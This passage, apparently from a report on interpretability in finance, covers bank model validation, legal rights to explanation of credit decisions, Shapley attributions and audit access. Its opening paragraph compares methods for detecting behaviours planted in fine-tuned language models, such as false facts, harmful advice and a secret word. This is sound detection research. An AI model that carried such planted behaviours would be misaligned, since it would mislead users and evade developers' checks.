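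Delta-Crosscoder did not beat a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no trained dictionary. The lens translates the differences between the two models' activations into words, which an agent uses as clues while questioning the model. Kassem and colleagues had a grader infer the planted behaviour from each crosscoder's output, and compared its scores with the best published scores for the lens. The two methods were about level on false facts and harmful advice, and both had perfect scores on the secret word. The lens did better on a model that had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The comparison is imperfect because the agent using the lens could ask follow-up questions and the grader could not, but a developer checking a fine-tuned model has little reason to rule such questions out. A crosscoder has a clearer advantage when the models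 have different architectures, because their activations cannot be directly subtracted.

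## Validating a model in a bank

After the developers have chosen a model, a large bank asks a validator to approve it. The validator usually works in risk management and did not help build the model. Validators work mostly from documents, test results and whatever access the developers allow, and they normally have to decide before the bank has used the model to make any real loans.

American validators work from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had followed since 2011.

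### What the regulators ask for, and of whom

Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or misstate its accounts because it acted on a model's output. Some of this risk comes from the model itself and grows with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the flaws in its data. The rest depends on how the bank uses it. A network that accepts or rejects every personal loan deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts how much cash a branch will need, even if the two are equally complex. The agencies also want banks to look at models together, because several that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time. Opacity makes this harder, because a validator can list the inputs that two networks share but can't tell from the list whether both depend heavily on the same one.

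Validation has three parts. The validator assesses whether the model's design makes sense (its conceptual soundness), compares its predictions with what happened (which the agencies call outcomes analysis) and checks that it keeps working as conditions change. All three should involve "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

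A validator can challenge a logistic regression fairly directly, by objecting to a particular weight and asking the developers to defend it. The validator has no basis for objecting to individual numbers in a neural network, and can therefore challenge only the choice of data, the tests and any explanation the developers supply.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to a smaller bank that depends on many complex models. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this more carefully and states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

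The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that discusses them with customers. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that the new version applies narrowly to traditional models and basic AI.

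### A credit model with no results yet

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets wants to replace its old lending process, in which loan officers used a simple scorecard, with a neural network. The network predicts whether an applicant will default within two years. The developers trained it on past loans, then ran it on 100,000 applications from three years ago that had played no part in training. The bank had approved 60,000 of those applicants at the time, and 3,000 of them (5 percent) defaulted. The network would also have approved 60,000, but not the same ones:

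| Applicants | Number | Defaults within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by both | 50,000 | 2,000 (4%) |
| Approved by the old process only | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Approved by the network only | 10,000 | Unknown |
| Rejected by both | 30,000 | Unknown |

Wherever the outcome is known, the network looks good. The loans it would have dropped went bad two and a half times as often as the loans it would have kept. But it would have replaced them with loans to 10,000 people whom the bank turned away, and nobody knows whether those people would have repaid. The network predicts that 4 percent of them would have defaulted. If the true share is x, the default rate on the new set of loans is:

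(2,000 + 10,000x) / 60,000

If x is 4 percent, the network lowers the rate from 5 to 4 percent, and the bank should adopt it. If x is 10 percent, the rate stays at 5 percent, and if x is higher, the network is worse than the process it replaces. The case for the network therefore depends on x, which the bank can't determine from test data, however much it has.

A network's prediction can be wrong for applicants with new jobs even when it is right for similar borrowers in the held-out data. Suppose that 12,000 applicants had been in their jobs for less than six months, and that loan officers approved only 2,000 of them, nearly always because a relative had agreed to guarantee the loan. The officers recorded this in the paper files, but it never reached the database. Only 80 of the 2,000 borrowers (4 percent) defaulted. A network trained on loans like these learns that a new job doesn't increase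 the risk of default. Its prediction for this group is right on held-out loans because the same officers selected those borrowers.

Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 newly approved applicants have new jobs and no guarantor, and that 20 percent of them would default, while the other 4,000 would default at the predicted 4 percent. That makes 1,360 defaults, so x is 13.6 percent and the default rate on the new loans is 5.6 percent. The bank would have replaced its lending process with a worse one, based on test results that contained no errors.

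### Conceptual soundness without a theory

Some of a bank's models rest on a theory that a validator can check. A model that prices a bond option, for example, makes explicit assumptions about how interest rates move. The credit network has no such theory. For models like this, the agencies suggest that other assessments may be more practical, such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The bank can choose between them, so a validator can follow the guidance by benchmarking the model to other models, without interpreting it.

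A validator who chooses benchmarking might fit a logistic regression to the same past loans and compare its predictions with the network's. The two models would make largely similar predictions for applicants with new jobs, because both learned from borrowers whom the loan officers had already screened. This similarity would reassure the validator even though both models were wrong. Comparing the network with the old lending process is more useful because it identifies the 10,000 people who would get a different decision, but it can't show which process is right about them.

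A validator who chooses interpretation could start with a counterfactual edit. The validator takes 1,000 applications from people with ten years in their jobs, changes the ten years to three months, leaves everything else alone and runs the network again. If the average predicted risk rises only from 4.0 to 4.1 percent, anyone who has worked in lending will want to know why. The validator could have found the same problem by reading the benchmark's weights as well as its predictions, because the weight on time in the job would have been close to zero.

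The edit doesn't prove that the network is wrong, since new jobs might really be harmless. To find out, the validator can use the result of the edit to pick 200 paper files to read, all on approved applicants with new jobs. If 190 of the files mention a guarantor, the validator has found the cause and can send the model back.

I made this example easy to interpret, because the flaw involves a single input with a familiar meaning and a lender would find the network's treatment of it odd. The validator's edits might not reveal a flaw that depended on a combination of five inputs. Edits can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in one job, and the network's response to them means little. A validator can also explain away an odd result. They could easily make the plausible argument that people with new jobs are often ambitious and have just had a pay rise, and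 so let the flaw through. Heatmaps did not lead the typical participant in Adebayo and colleagues' study to reject a defective model, and a validator under pressure to approve a profitable one could be just as lenient.

### Outcomes, monitoring and the two-year wait

Opacity hinders outcomes analysis least, because a bank can compare predicted with actual defaults without knowing how the model works. The main difficulty is delay, since the agencies expect validation before a model's first use and a two-year prediction takes two years to check. If a bank urgently needs a model, the agencies allow it to use the model before validation is complete, provided that it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

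When the results are bad, the agencies suggest adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model, and the right choice depends on the cause. If every group of borrowers defaults one and a half times as often as predicted, perhaps because the economy has weakened, the bank can scale up all the predictions and keep the network's ranking. If the excess defaults come entirely from people with new jobs, scaling up all the predictions would penalise the other borrowers, whose predictions were accurate. Breaking down defaults by time in the job would distinguish the two cases, but somebody has to think of checking that factor, as with the hospital tags on X-rays.

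While they wait for defaults, banks usually monitor whether the applicants themselves are changing. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of applicants in each category and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the share of applicants with new jobs rises from 12 to 18 percent. The index is 0.06 × ln(0.18/0.12) − 0.06 × ln(0.82/0.88), or about 0.03. Many banks regard anything below 0.1 as stable, so nobody would investigate. Yet the bank now has 50 percent more of the applicants for whom its network makes the largest errors. The index measures how far an input has moved but doesn't account for how the model uses it. A validator who knew that the network ignored time in the job could have asked for a much tighter limit on that input.

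### Models bought from a vendor

Many banks buy their credit models from vendors, whose secrecy can make large models even harder to understand. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) considers this a stricter standard than before, and reports that some professionals worry about what it means for banks that rely heavily on outside models.

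If a vendor had built the model, the bank in the example could still discover that the model ignored time in the job by editing applications and resubmitting them. Finding out why would be much harder, because the files that mention guarantors may belong to other banks whose loans the vendor used for training, and the validator has no right to see them. In that position I would value a contract that gives access to the development data more than one that supplies attribution scores, which the vendor computes and the bank often can't check.

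### Whether tested performance is enough

The best-known argument that interpretation is unnecessary comes from medicine. In a 2019 article on black-box medical decisions, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Patients were right to take both, because careful observation had shown that they worked. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a good test is a stronger reason for trust than an explanation, and requiring an explanation may lead to more deaths if the explainable system is less accurate. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued that doctors can be justified in relying on an opaque system if they have good reason to think it produces its results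 by a reliable process.

Much of this applies to banks. The story of the ambitious applicant with a new pay rise is the sort of convincing explanation that London warns about. For some models, testing is also clearly enough. If a network forecasts withdrawals from cash machines, the bank can compare the forecast for every machine with the actual withdrawals the next day, including the machines for which the forecast was bad. If the network has been accurate for a year, and the bank will notice within days when it stops being accurate, knowing what it relies on adds little.

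For the credit network, the argument holds for the 60,000 applicants whose outcomes are known. The network ranks them better than the old process did, and it doesn't much matter how. The argument fails for the other 10,000, because the bank has never tested the network on people like them. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to the kind of patients who will later receive it, compare them with similar patients who did not get it, and make everyone wait for the results. The network's test set contains only people the old process had approved, which is like testing a drug only on patients whose doctors expected them to recover anyway.

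The bank can fix this by running its own trial. It could lend to 500 randomly chosen applicants from the group that only the network would approve. If the network's predictions are right, about 20 of them will default within two years. At the true rate of 13.6 percent, about 68 will, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the meantime, the bank can use the network only for applicants whom the old process would also have approved. The trial doesn't require anyone to interpret the network, and the error results in about 68 bad loans instead of the 1,360 that a full launch would have produced.

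Defenders of tested performance therefore have a good answer even in this case, but the trial takes two years. Checking the results early doesn't help much. If a tenth of the eventual defaults appear in the first six months, the bank should by then see two defaults if the network is right and five at the break-even rate of 10 percent. Even at the break-even rate, there is about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer. The counterfactual edit and the 200 files would take perhaps a week. The bank would still want the trial afterwards, since the validator might have missed something else, but it could correct the obvious flaw first instead of testing a model for two years and then rejecting it.

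A trial also can't test the model under conditions that don't occur while it runs. Loans made in good years reveal little about how the same borrowers would behave in a recession. Interpretation can't show how they would behave either, but it can show the bank what to worry about. For example, if the network relies heavily on applicants' savings, the validator can ask what happens to its predictions when many people spend their savings at once.

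I think interpretation helps a validator most when outcomes are slow to arrive or missing for the people who matter, and helps little when they are quick and complete. I base this on an invented example with convenient numbers, and nobody seems to have measured how often real validators catch flaws this way. A good way to measure it would be to plant defects in models, then give some validators explanations and others only test results.

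A bank also has to establish more than a model's accuracy. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons for the decision, and an accuracy figure cannot provide them.

### The gap for generative and agentic AI

Banks increasingly use the kinds of AI that the April guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the guidance to national banks, promised that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, would come "in the near future". According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, a later OCC report repeated the promise and listed a lack of explainability among the problems of more advanced AI. There was no sign of the request in early December.

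The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since a footnote leaves other kinds of AI under the April guidance. Credit decisions are among the uses it covers. It indicates what an examiner may ask about, but it creates no new expectations for banks.

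The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by the consequences of failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, and less by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC warns in a passage on compliance that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the rules. Explainability is also one of the factors in rating a system's risk, but most of the OCC's framework concerns permissions, testing, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

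Regulators' questions to banks have a similar emphasis. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have been asking whether banks use Chinese models, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank can answer all of these questions without knowing why a model produced any particular output. This emphasis may be right for an agent that can move money, since the harm is immediate, but it is less useful for a language model that summarises loan applications and leaves out the guarantor.

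Even if regulators did ask for an interpretation of a language model, it isn't obvious what a validator would do. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read a model's activations did not help anyone predict what would change its answer. A bank that wants to know whether its model's summaries omit guarantors can put guarantors into 500 sample applications and count how many summaries leave them out.

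### Britain, Canada and the human in the loop

Britain has one set of principles for all kinds of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in Supervisory Statement 1/23, published in 2023. The statement covers banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and lists interpretability among the factors they may consider when judging a model's complexity. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at its meetings with regulated firms, several participants called the statement pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Regulated firms have an interest in avoiding more detailed rules, but they also have to apply the principles every day.

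The British statement doesn't exclude generative AI, so people in the industry have begun to work out how it applies. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how to extend the statement to prompts and the systems that fetch documents for a language model. One member thought a language model's written reasoning could help trace decisions. It could, though a validator would still have to check the reasoning by editing the input.

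Canada's rules are broader still. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution, with no threshold like the American $30 billion, although smaller institutions can do less. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative AI. A large bank that operates in both countries could therefore have to include a language model in its model risk programme in Toronto but not in New York. The American approach avoids putting chatbots through tests designed for statistical estimates, but until the agencies write something else, the bank's validators have no guidance on what would be a sufficient test of a chatbot.

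Many banks fill this gap with human review, in which an employee approves each output before anyone acts on it. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, called this inadequate for generative AI (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They want banks to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as banks would have done before the technology arrived. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a person check everything autonomous agents do is unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

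The credit example supports them, even though its network isn't generative. A loan officer who reviews the network's approvals one by one sees a tidy application and a predicted risk of 4 percent. The screen doesn't show that the network ignores time in the job, and the officer won't learn for up to two years whether the borrower repaid. The officer might catch a typing error in the applicant's income, but has almost no chance of noticing a flaw visible only across thousands of applications. Someone responsible for the whole process could compare the network's approvals with the old ones, order the trial and read the files.

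An FSB consultation report describes six forms of human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. They range from approval of every decision to high-level command, and include "kill switches" for stopping a system and procedures for contesting its outputs. A kill switch works just as well on an opaque system, but a procedure for contesting a decision helps an applicant much less if nobody at the bank can find out what the decision was based on.

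## Reconstructing a single decision so that someone can answer for it

A validator approves a model for thousands of applicants at once, but disputes arise over single decisions, when an applicant the bank has turned down asks why. Suppose an applicant has high card balances and a short credit history. The bank's model gives a risk score of 100, and the bank lends to nobody who scores above 50. Someone then has to establish whether responsibility lies with the bank, the company that supplied the model, or the manager who chose 50 as the limit. An auditor will want records, such as the data the model received and the version that was running, and everyone will want to know what the score depended on.

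Law and contracts determine who is responsible for a decision, and a good log records what happened. But a log could contain every input and the exact score without showing which inputs mattered. Finding that out requires interpreting the model, which can be as simple as changing an input and running the model again.

### Specific reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, also entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and writing that the applicant failed to reach the necessary score does not comply. The Act covers only credit, so it does not entitle a job applicant rejected by a hiring model to an explanation.

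The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed opaque models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered decisions based on complex algorithms. In a press release about it, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owe specific reasons even when they use such algorithms. According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), this applied even if the lender could not accurately identify the reasons. Such a lender would have had to find them out or use another model.

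The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons that a lender can tick. Lenders could not rely on the list if it didn't describe the real reason specifically and accurately. For example, a bank that cut someone's credit limit because of particular spending habits could not just tick "purchasing history".

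The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the second among them. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But the bureau no longer officially maintains that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give them, and a lender may reasonably expect less pressure from it on this point. Applicants can still sue, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how their lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

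### A dispute over ten euros a month

European law also covers decisions outside lending. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case on what this phrase means began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed CK's credit standing automatically and found it insufficient.

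Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation without disclosing anything more.

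CK went back to court, and the new court appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value assigned to CK for every factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

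On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a firm can't escape the duty because its system is complicated. The lender in the earlier toy example therefore could not satisfy the Court by publishing the 2,201 numbers of its network.

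The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It suggested that a firm might comply by telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A firm that can run the model on altered data can measure this with a counterfactual edit, so it may be able to meet its European duty without anyone understanding the inside of the model.

The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation can be concise and intelligible but false, and CK had good reason to suspect this one. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real result, including any difference between that result and the one it had disclosed.

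Checking such an explanation may require information that the firm regards as a trade secret, or data about other people. The Court ruled that the firm must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) confirms that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. CK may never see the formula, but someone independent of the company can. This check works only if the authority has staff who can test a model.

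### A newer right with an uncertain start

The GDPR right applies mainly to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for decisions a person makes based on a system's output, as when a loan officer rejects an applicant after looking at a risk score. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer, the organisation that used the system, must provide these explanations.

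The right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Recruitment and credit scoring are on the list, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, and for this reason an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, considers its practical value limited. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) sees it as a useful complement to the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for guidelines under which firms would explain significant decisions without being asked and would have to give reasons for any refusal.

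It isn't clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for this right. But in July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the related duties, until 2 December 2027. It did not mention Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same two dates and has no separate entry for the right. The right therefore seems to have taken effect on schedule, before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

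Under another provision of the July regulation, the Act will apply to organisations using high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this gives people no claim under Article 86 involving today's systems unless those systems are significantly redesigned after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court may read the text more generously, but for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

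### Two correct reasons for one refusal

All these laws assume that a decision has reasons that a firm can find and state. The applicant from the start of this section shows why that can be difficult even with a very simple formula. Suppose the bank's model is:

risk score = 40A + 30B + 30AB

A is 1 if the applicant has high card balances, and B is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history; otherwise each is 0. The last term adds 30 points if the applicant has both problems. This applicant has both, so the score is 100. The bank wants to know how much of the score is due to each problem.

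Shapley values are a popular way of dividing it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share out a group's winnings among its members, and the attribution method SHAP applies them to models. The calculation starts from a comparison case, here someone with neither problem and a score of 0. It then changes the features to the applicant's, one at a time. If the card balances change first, they add 40 points and the credit history then adds 60. If the history changes first, it adds 30 and the balances add 70. Averaging over the two orders gives:

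card balances: (40 + 70) / 2 = 55

credit history: (60 + 30) / 2 = 45

With more features, the method averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of feature i = average of (score just after i changes − score just before)

Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The calculation needs only the scores for the roughly one million combinations of changed and unchanged features, but most software still estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model.

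The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score. Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, which is much of the method's appeal. But those conditions don't determine the comparison case, and changing it changes the answer:

| Comparison case | Its score | Points due to card balances | Points due to credit history |
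| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| High card balances only | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Short credit history only | 30 | 70 | 0 |

In the second row, the applicant and the comparison case both have high balances, so the balances can't explain any of the difference between them. Depending on the comparison case, the bank could truthfully name the card balances as the main reason for the refusal or leave them out. The choice of baseline image causes the same problem for Integrated Gradients.

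American law allows lenders some of this freedom. The official commentary on Regulation B has long permitted more than one way of choosing reasons from a scoring system. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with all applicants, or compared with those who only just passed.

Suppose that, of every 100 applicants, 70 have neither problem, 10 have only high balances, 15 have only a short history and 5 have both. Averaging the Shapley values over all 100 gives 49 points to the balances and 37.5 to the history. But the applicants who only just passed are those with only high balances, who score 40 against a limit of 50. If the rejected applicant is compared with them alone, the balances get 0 points and the history gets 60. The main reason given in the letter to the applicant would therefore depend on the comparison group, and the lender could justify either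 reason with a respectable method.

A counterfactual edit shows which changes would have led to a loan, without dividing up the score. The applicant would have scored 30 with low balances and 40 with a longer history, so either change would have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement, and it is more useful to someone who wants to reapply. It also depends on the bank's limit, as it should. If the limit were 35, only the lower balances would have led to a loan, but the Shapley values would be the same because they divide up only the score.

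When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose between versions of the Shapley calculation. Suppose a model uses only card balances, and everyone with high balances also has a store card. One version changes the model's inputs directly and gives the store card no points. Another calculates the score to expect from someone about whom only one fact is known. Because the store card reveals as much as the balances do, this version splits the points equally between them. The equal split may help someone studying who gets refused, but a letter that listed the store card as a reason would be inaccurate. The commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the system actually scored.

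### How often explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The practitioners mostly resolved these conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. The study also compared six attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, on models of tabular data, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. The comparison tested whether two methods picked the same most important features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the score.

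How often this happens depends on the model, the data and the number of features compared. Two methods' lists can also overlap heavily by chance. If a model has seven features and each method picks five at random, the lists will share about 71 percent of their features on average. Agreement on the first reason is a harder test, and it matters more to someone who receives a letter with only a few reasons.

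Some of the disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A slope measures the effect of a small change, and a Shapley value measures a share of the difference from a comparison case. A developer can look at both and run an experiment. In a dispute, however, the firm that produces the explanation has an interest in the outcome. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations of opaque models are unsuitable for such adversarial situations because the firm can choose among many defensible methods and settings. A bank that suspected its record of an applicant's card balances was wrong, for example, might prefer the method that names only the credit history.

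Some explanations are still useful despite this danger. A firm can commit to a method and a comparison group, and record both, before any dispute begins. An applicant's lawyer could still object to the choice, but would know that the firm hadn't made it to win this case. Counterfactual statements give the firm less freedom to pick a favourable explanation, because each one is either true or false of the model, though the firm could still choose which true ones to disclose.

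Different methods can also serve different people. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) consider a European bank's system for blocking fraudulent card payments. The system uses boosted trees, which are not deep learning but cause similar difficulties. They recommend SHAP values for every payment, counterfactual statements for customers who dispute a block, and a simplified set of rules, extracted from the model each week, for auditors. But they base this on their own 1-to-5 ratings of each method, and did not measure how well people understood the explanations or whether auditors found more errors.

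The extracted rules received the top rating for auditability. That rating seems doubtful for single decisions, because the rules approximate the model's overall behaviour and can be wrong about the payment in dispute. An auditor who must explain one blocked payment would do better to rerun the real model.

### When the supplier has the evidence

A firm can only rerun a model it still has access to. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an automated decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, software and business rules that different companies control. An employer might buy a hiring filter from a software company, which built it on another company's language model and runs it on a third company's servers. The employer has to answer to the rejected candidate, but it may know only the candidate's CV and the filter's verdict.

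Using a supplier's model doesn't remove the legal duty. A 2022 commentary on JD Supra, written before the CFPB withdrew its circulars, warned lenders that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still binds them when they use other companies' models. Article 86 also places its duty on the deployer. Banks have the same difficulty when they validate vendors' models, but at that stage they can still refuse to buy, which is too late once a model has turned somebody down.

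The Court of Justice has partly closed this gap for credit scores. According to a commentary on Mondaq, it ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. One of its reasons was that the lender generally doesn't have the information needed to explain the score. The ruling is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, rather than from the phone company. This approach works well when one supplier produces one decisive score, but it is much harder to apply when a decision combines outputs from five companies and none of them was decisive.

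### Records that allow a rerun

Many firms' own records are also incomplete. According to Piernot, businesses often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but omit other things that shaped the result. A better log would prevent several kinds of dead end:

| Record | What is hard to establish without it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Whether the data were correct, and what a change to them would have done |
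| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What a language model had read before it answered |
| Limits and rules applied to the output | Whether the model or the firm's policy caused the refusal |
| Who approved the system, the limit and any override | Who has to answer for the decision |

The cutoff applied to a model's score is easy to overlook when reconstructing a decision. Suppose an applicant with high card balances and a long credit history has a risk score of 40. In spring the bank's cutoff is 50, and the applicant gets a loan. In autumn the bank lowers the cutoff to 35 and refuses an identical application. An attribution method will attribute the refusal to the card balances, and a counterfactual edit will show that lower balances would have led to a loan. Both are correct, but only the cutoff has changed since spring,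 not the model or the applicant. The person who lowered the cutoff should answer for the refusal, and no explanation of the model would reveal that.

When a model uses tables of numbers, its inputs take little space to store. The fraud system that Mestre and colleagues describe checks about 4.2 million payments a day, using 87 features for each. Storing these as four-byte numbers would take about 1.5 gigabytes a day, which fits on a memory stick. By their figures, about 0.08 percent of payments are fraudulent, the system catches 83 percent of those, and 71 percent of the payments it flags are fraudulent. It therefore flags around 1,100 legitimate payments a day. The bank can't know in advance which of those customers will complain, so it has to keep the inputs for all of them.

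Keeping the inputs and the exact version of the model is more useful than keeping an explanation, because an auditor can then reproduce the score and apply any method to it, including methods invented after the decision. If the bank has kept only the SHAP values from the day of the decision, nobody can later try a different comparison group or test a counterfactual edit. A firm that relies on a supplier's model should therefore require the supplier by contract to keep old versions and rerun them on request.

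Firms also need to keep the records until any dispute over the decision is settled. Regulation B requires lenders to keep the information used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Court of Justice ruled on CK's case more than five years after the first Austrian court had found in CK's favour. Keeping personal data for that long is risky, so a firm might delete most records after a fixed period and keep those of anyone who has complained.

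A language model's decisions are harder to reconstruct. Suppliers may update or withdraw the model, and even the same version can give different answers to the same prompt, because software usually picks each token partly at random. If an employer reruns a rejected CV 100 times and the model rejects it 60 times, the employer can use the log to prove that the original rejection happened, but that rejection was partly due to chance. The model's own explanation is too unreliable to serve as a record of the reasons. The employer can still edit the CV and see how the rejection rate changes, as Karvonen and colleagues did with prompts. If removing a gap in employment lowers the rate from 60 to 10 percent, the employer has found a reason it can give to the candidate, who can then dispute it.

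## Auditing a model from outside the company

An outside auditor depends on the company's cooperation even more than an employer that needs its supplier's help to rerun a rejected CV. A validator inside a bank can delay a model until the developers answer questions, but an outsider usually has to work with whatever the company agrees to provide. The terms of access therefore largely determine what the audit can establish.

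### What a company can let an auditor see

Suppose an auditor wants to check a lender's neural network. The lender could grant any of these:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Past decisions only | Look for patterns in who got a loan |
| Queries | Send invented applications, edit them and compare the decisions |
| Scores as well as decisions | Measure effects too small to change a decision |
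| Activations | Study what the network computes between input and output |
| Weights | Compute attributions, change activations, retrain a copy |
| Training data | Look for shortcuts the model could have learned |
| Internal documents and interviews | Compare the company's public statements with its own findings |

A company can also mix these levels. It might share its training data but not its weights, or show auditors its internal test results without letting them query the model.

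Auditors who have only a model's past decisions often train a second model to mimic them, then explain the second model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) shows that the explanation changes with the choice of second model, so a company can easily contest it. The paper's method uses the recorded decisions directly to estimate how much knowing one feature should change a guess about the outcome. It needs no new queries, whereas by default SHAP uses 500 per explanation and LIME uses 5,000.

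However, a feature can predict a decision without affecting it, like the store card in the earlier credit example. Finding such a feature still helps an auditor check whether refusals correlate with applicants' race in a system that doesn't take race as an input, but it doesn't show what the model based the refusals on.

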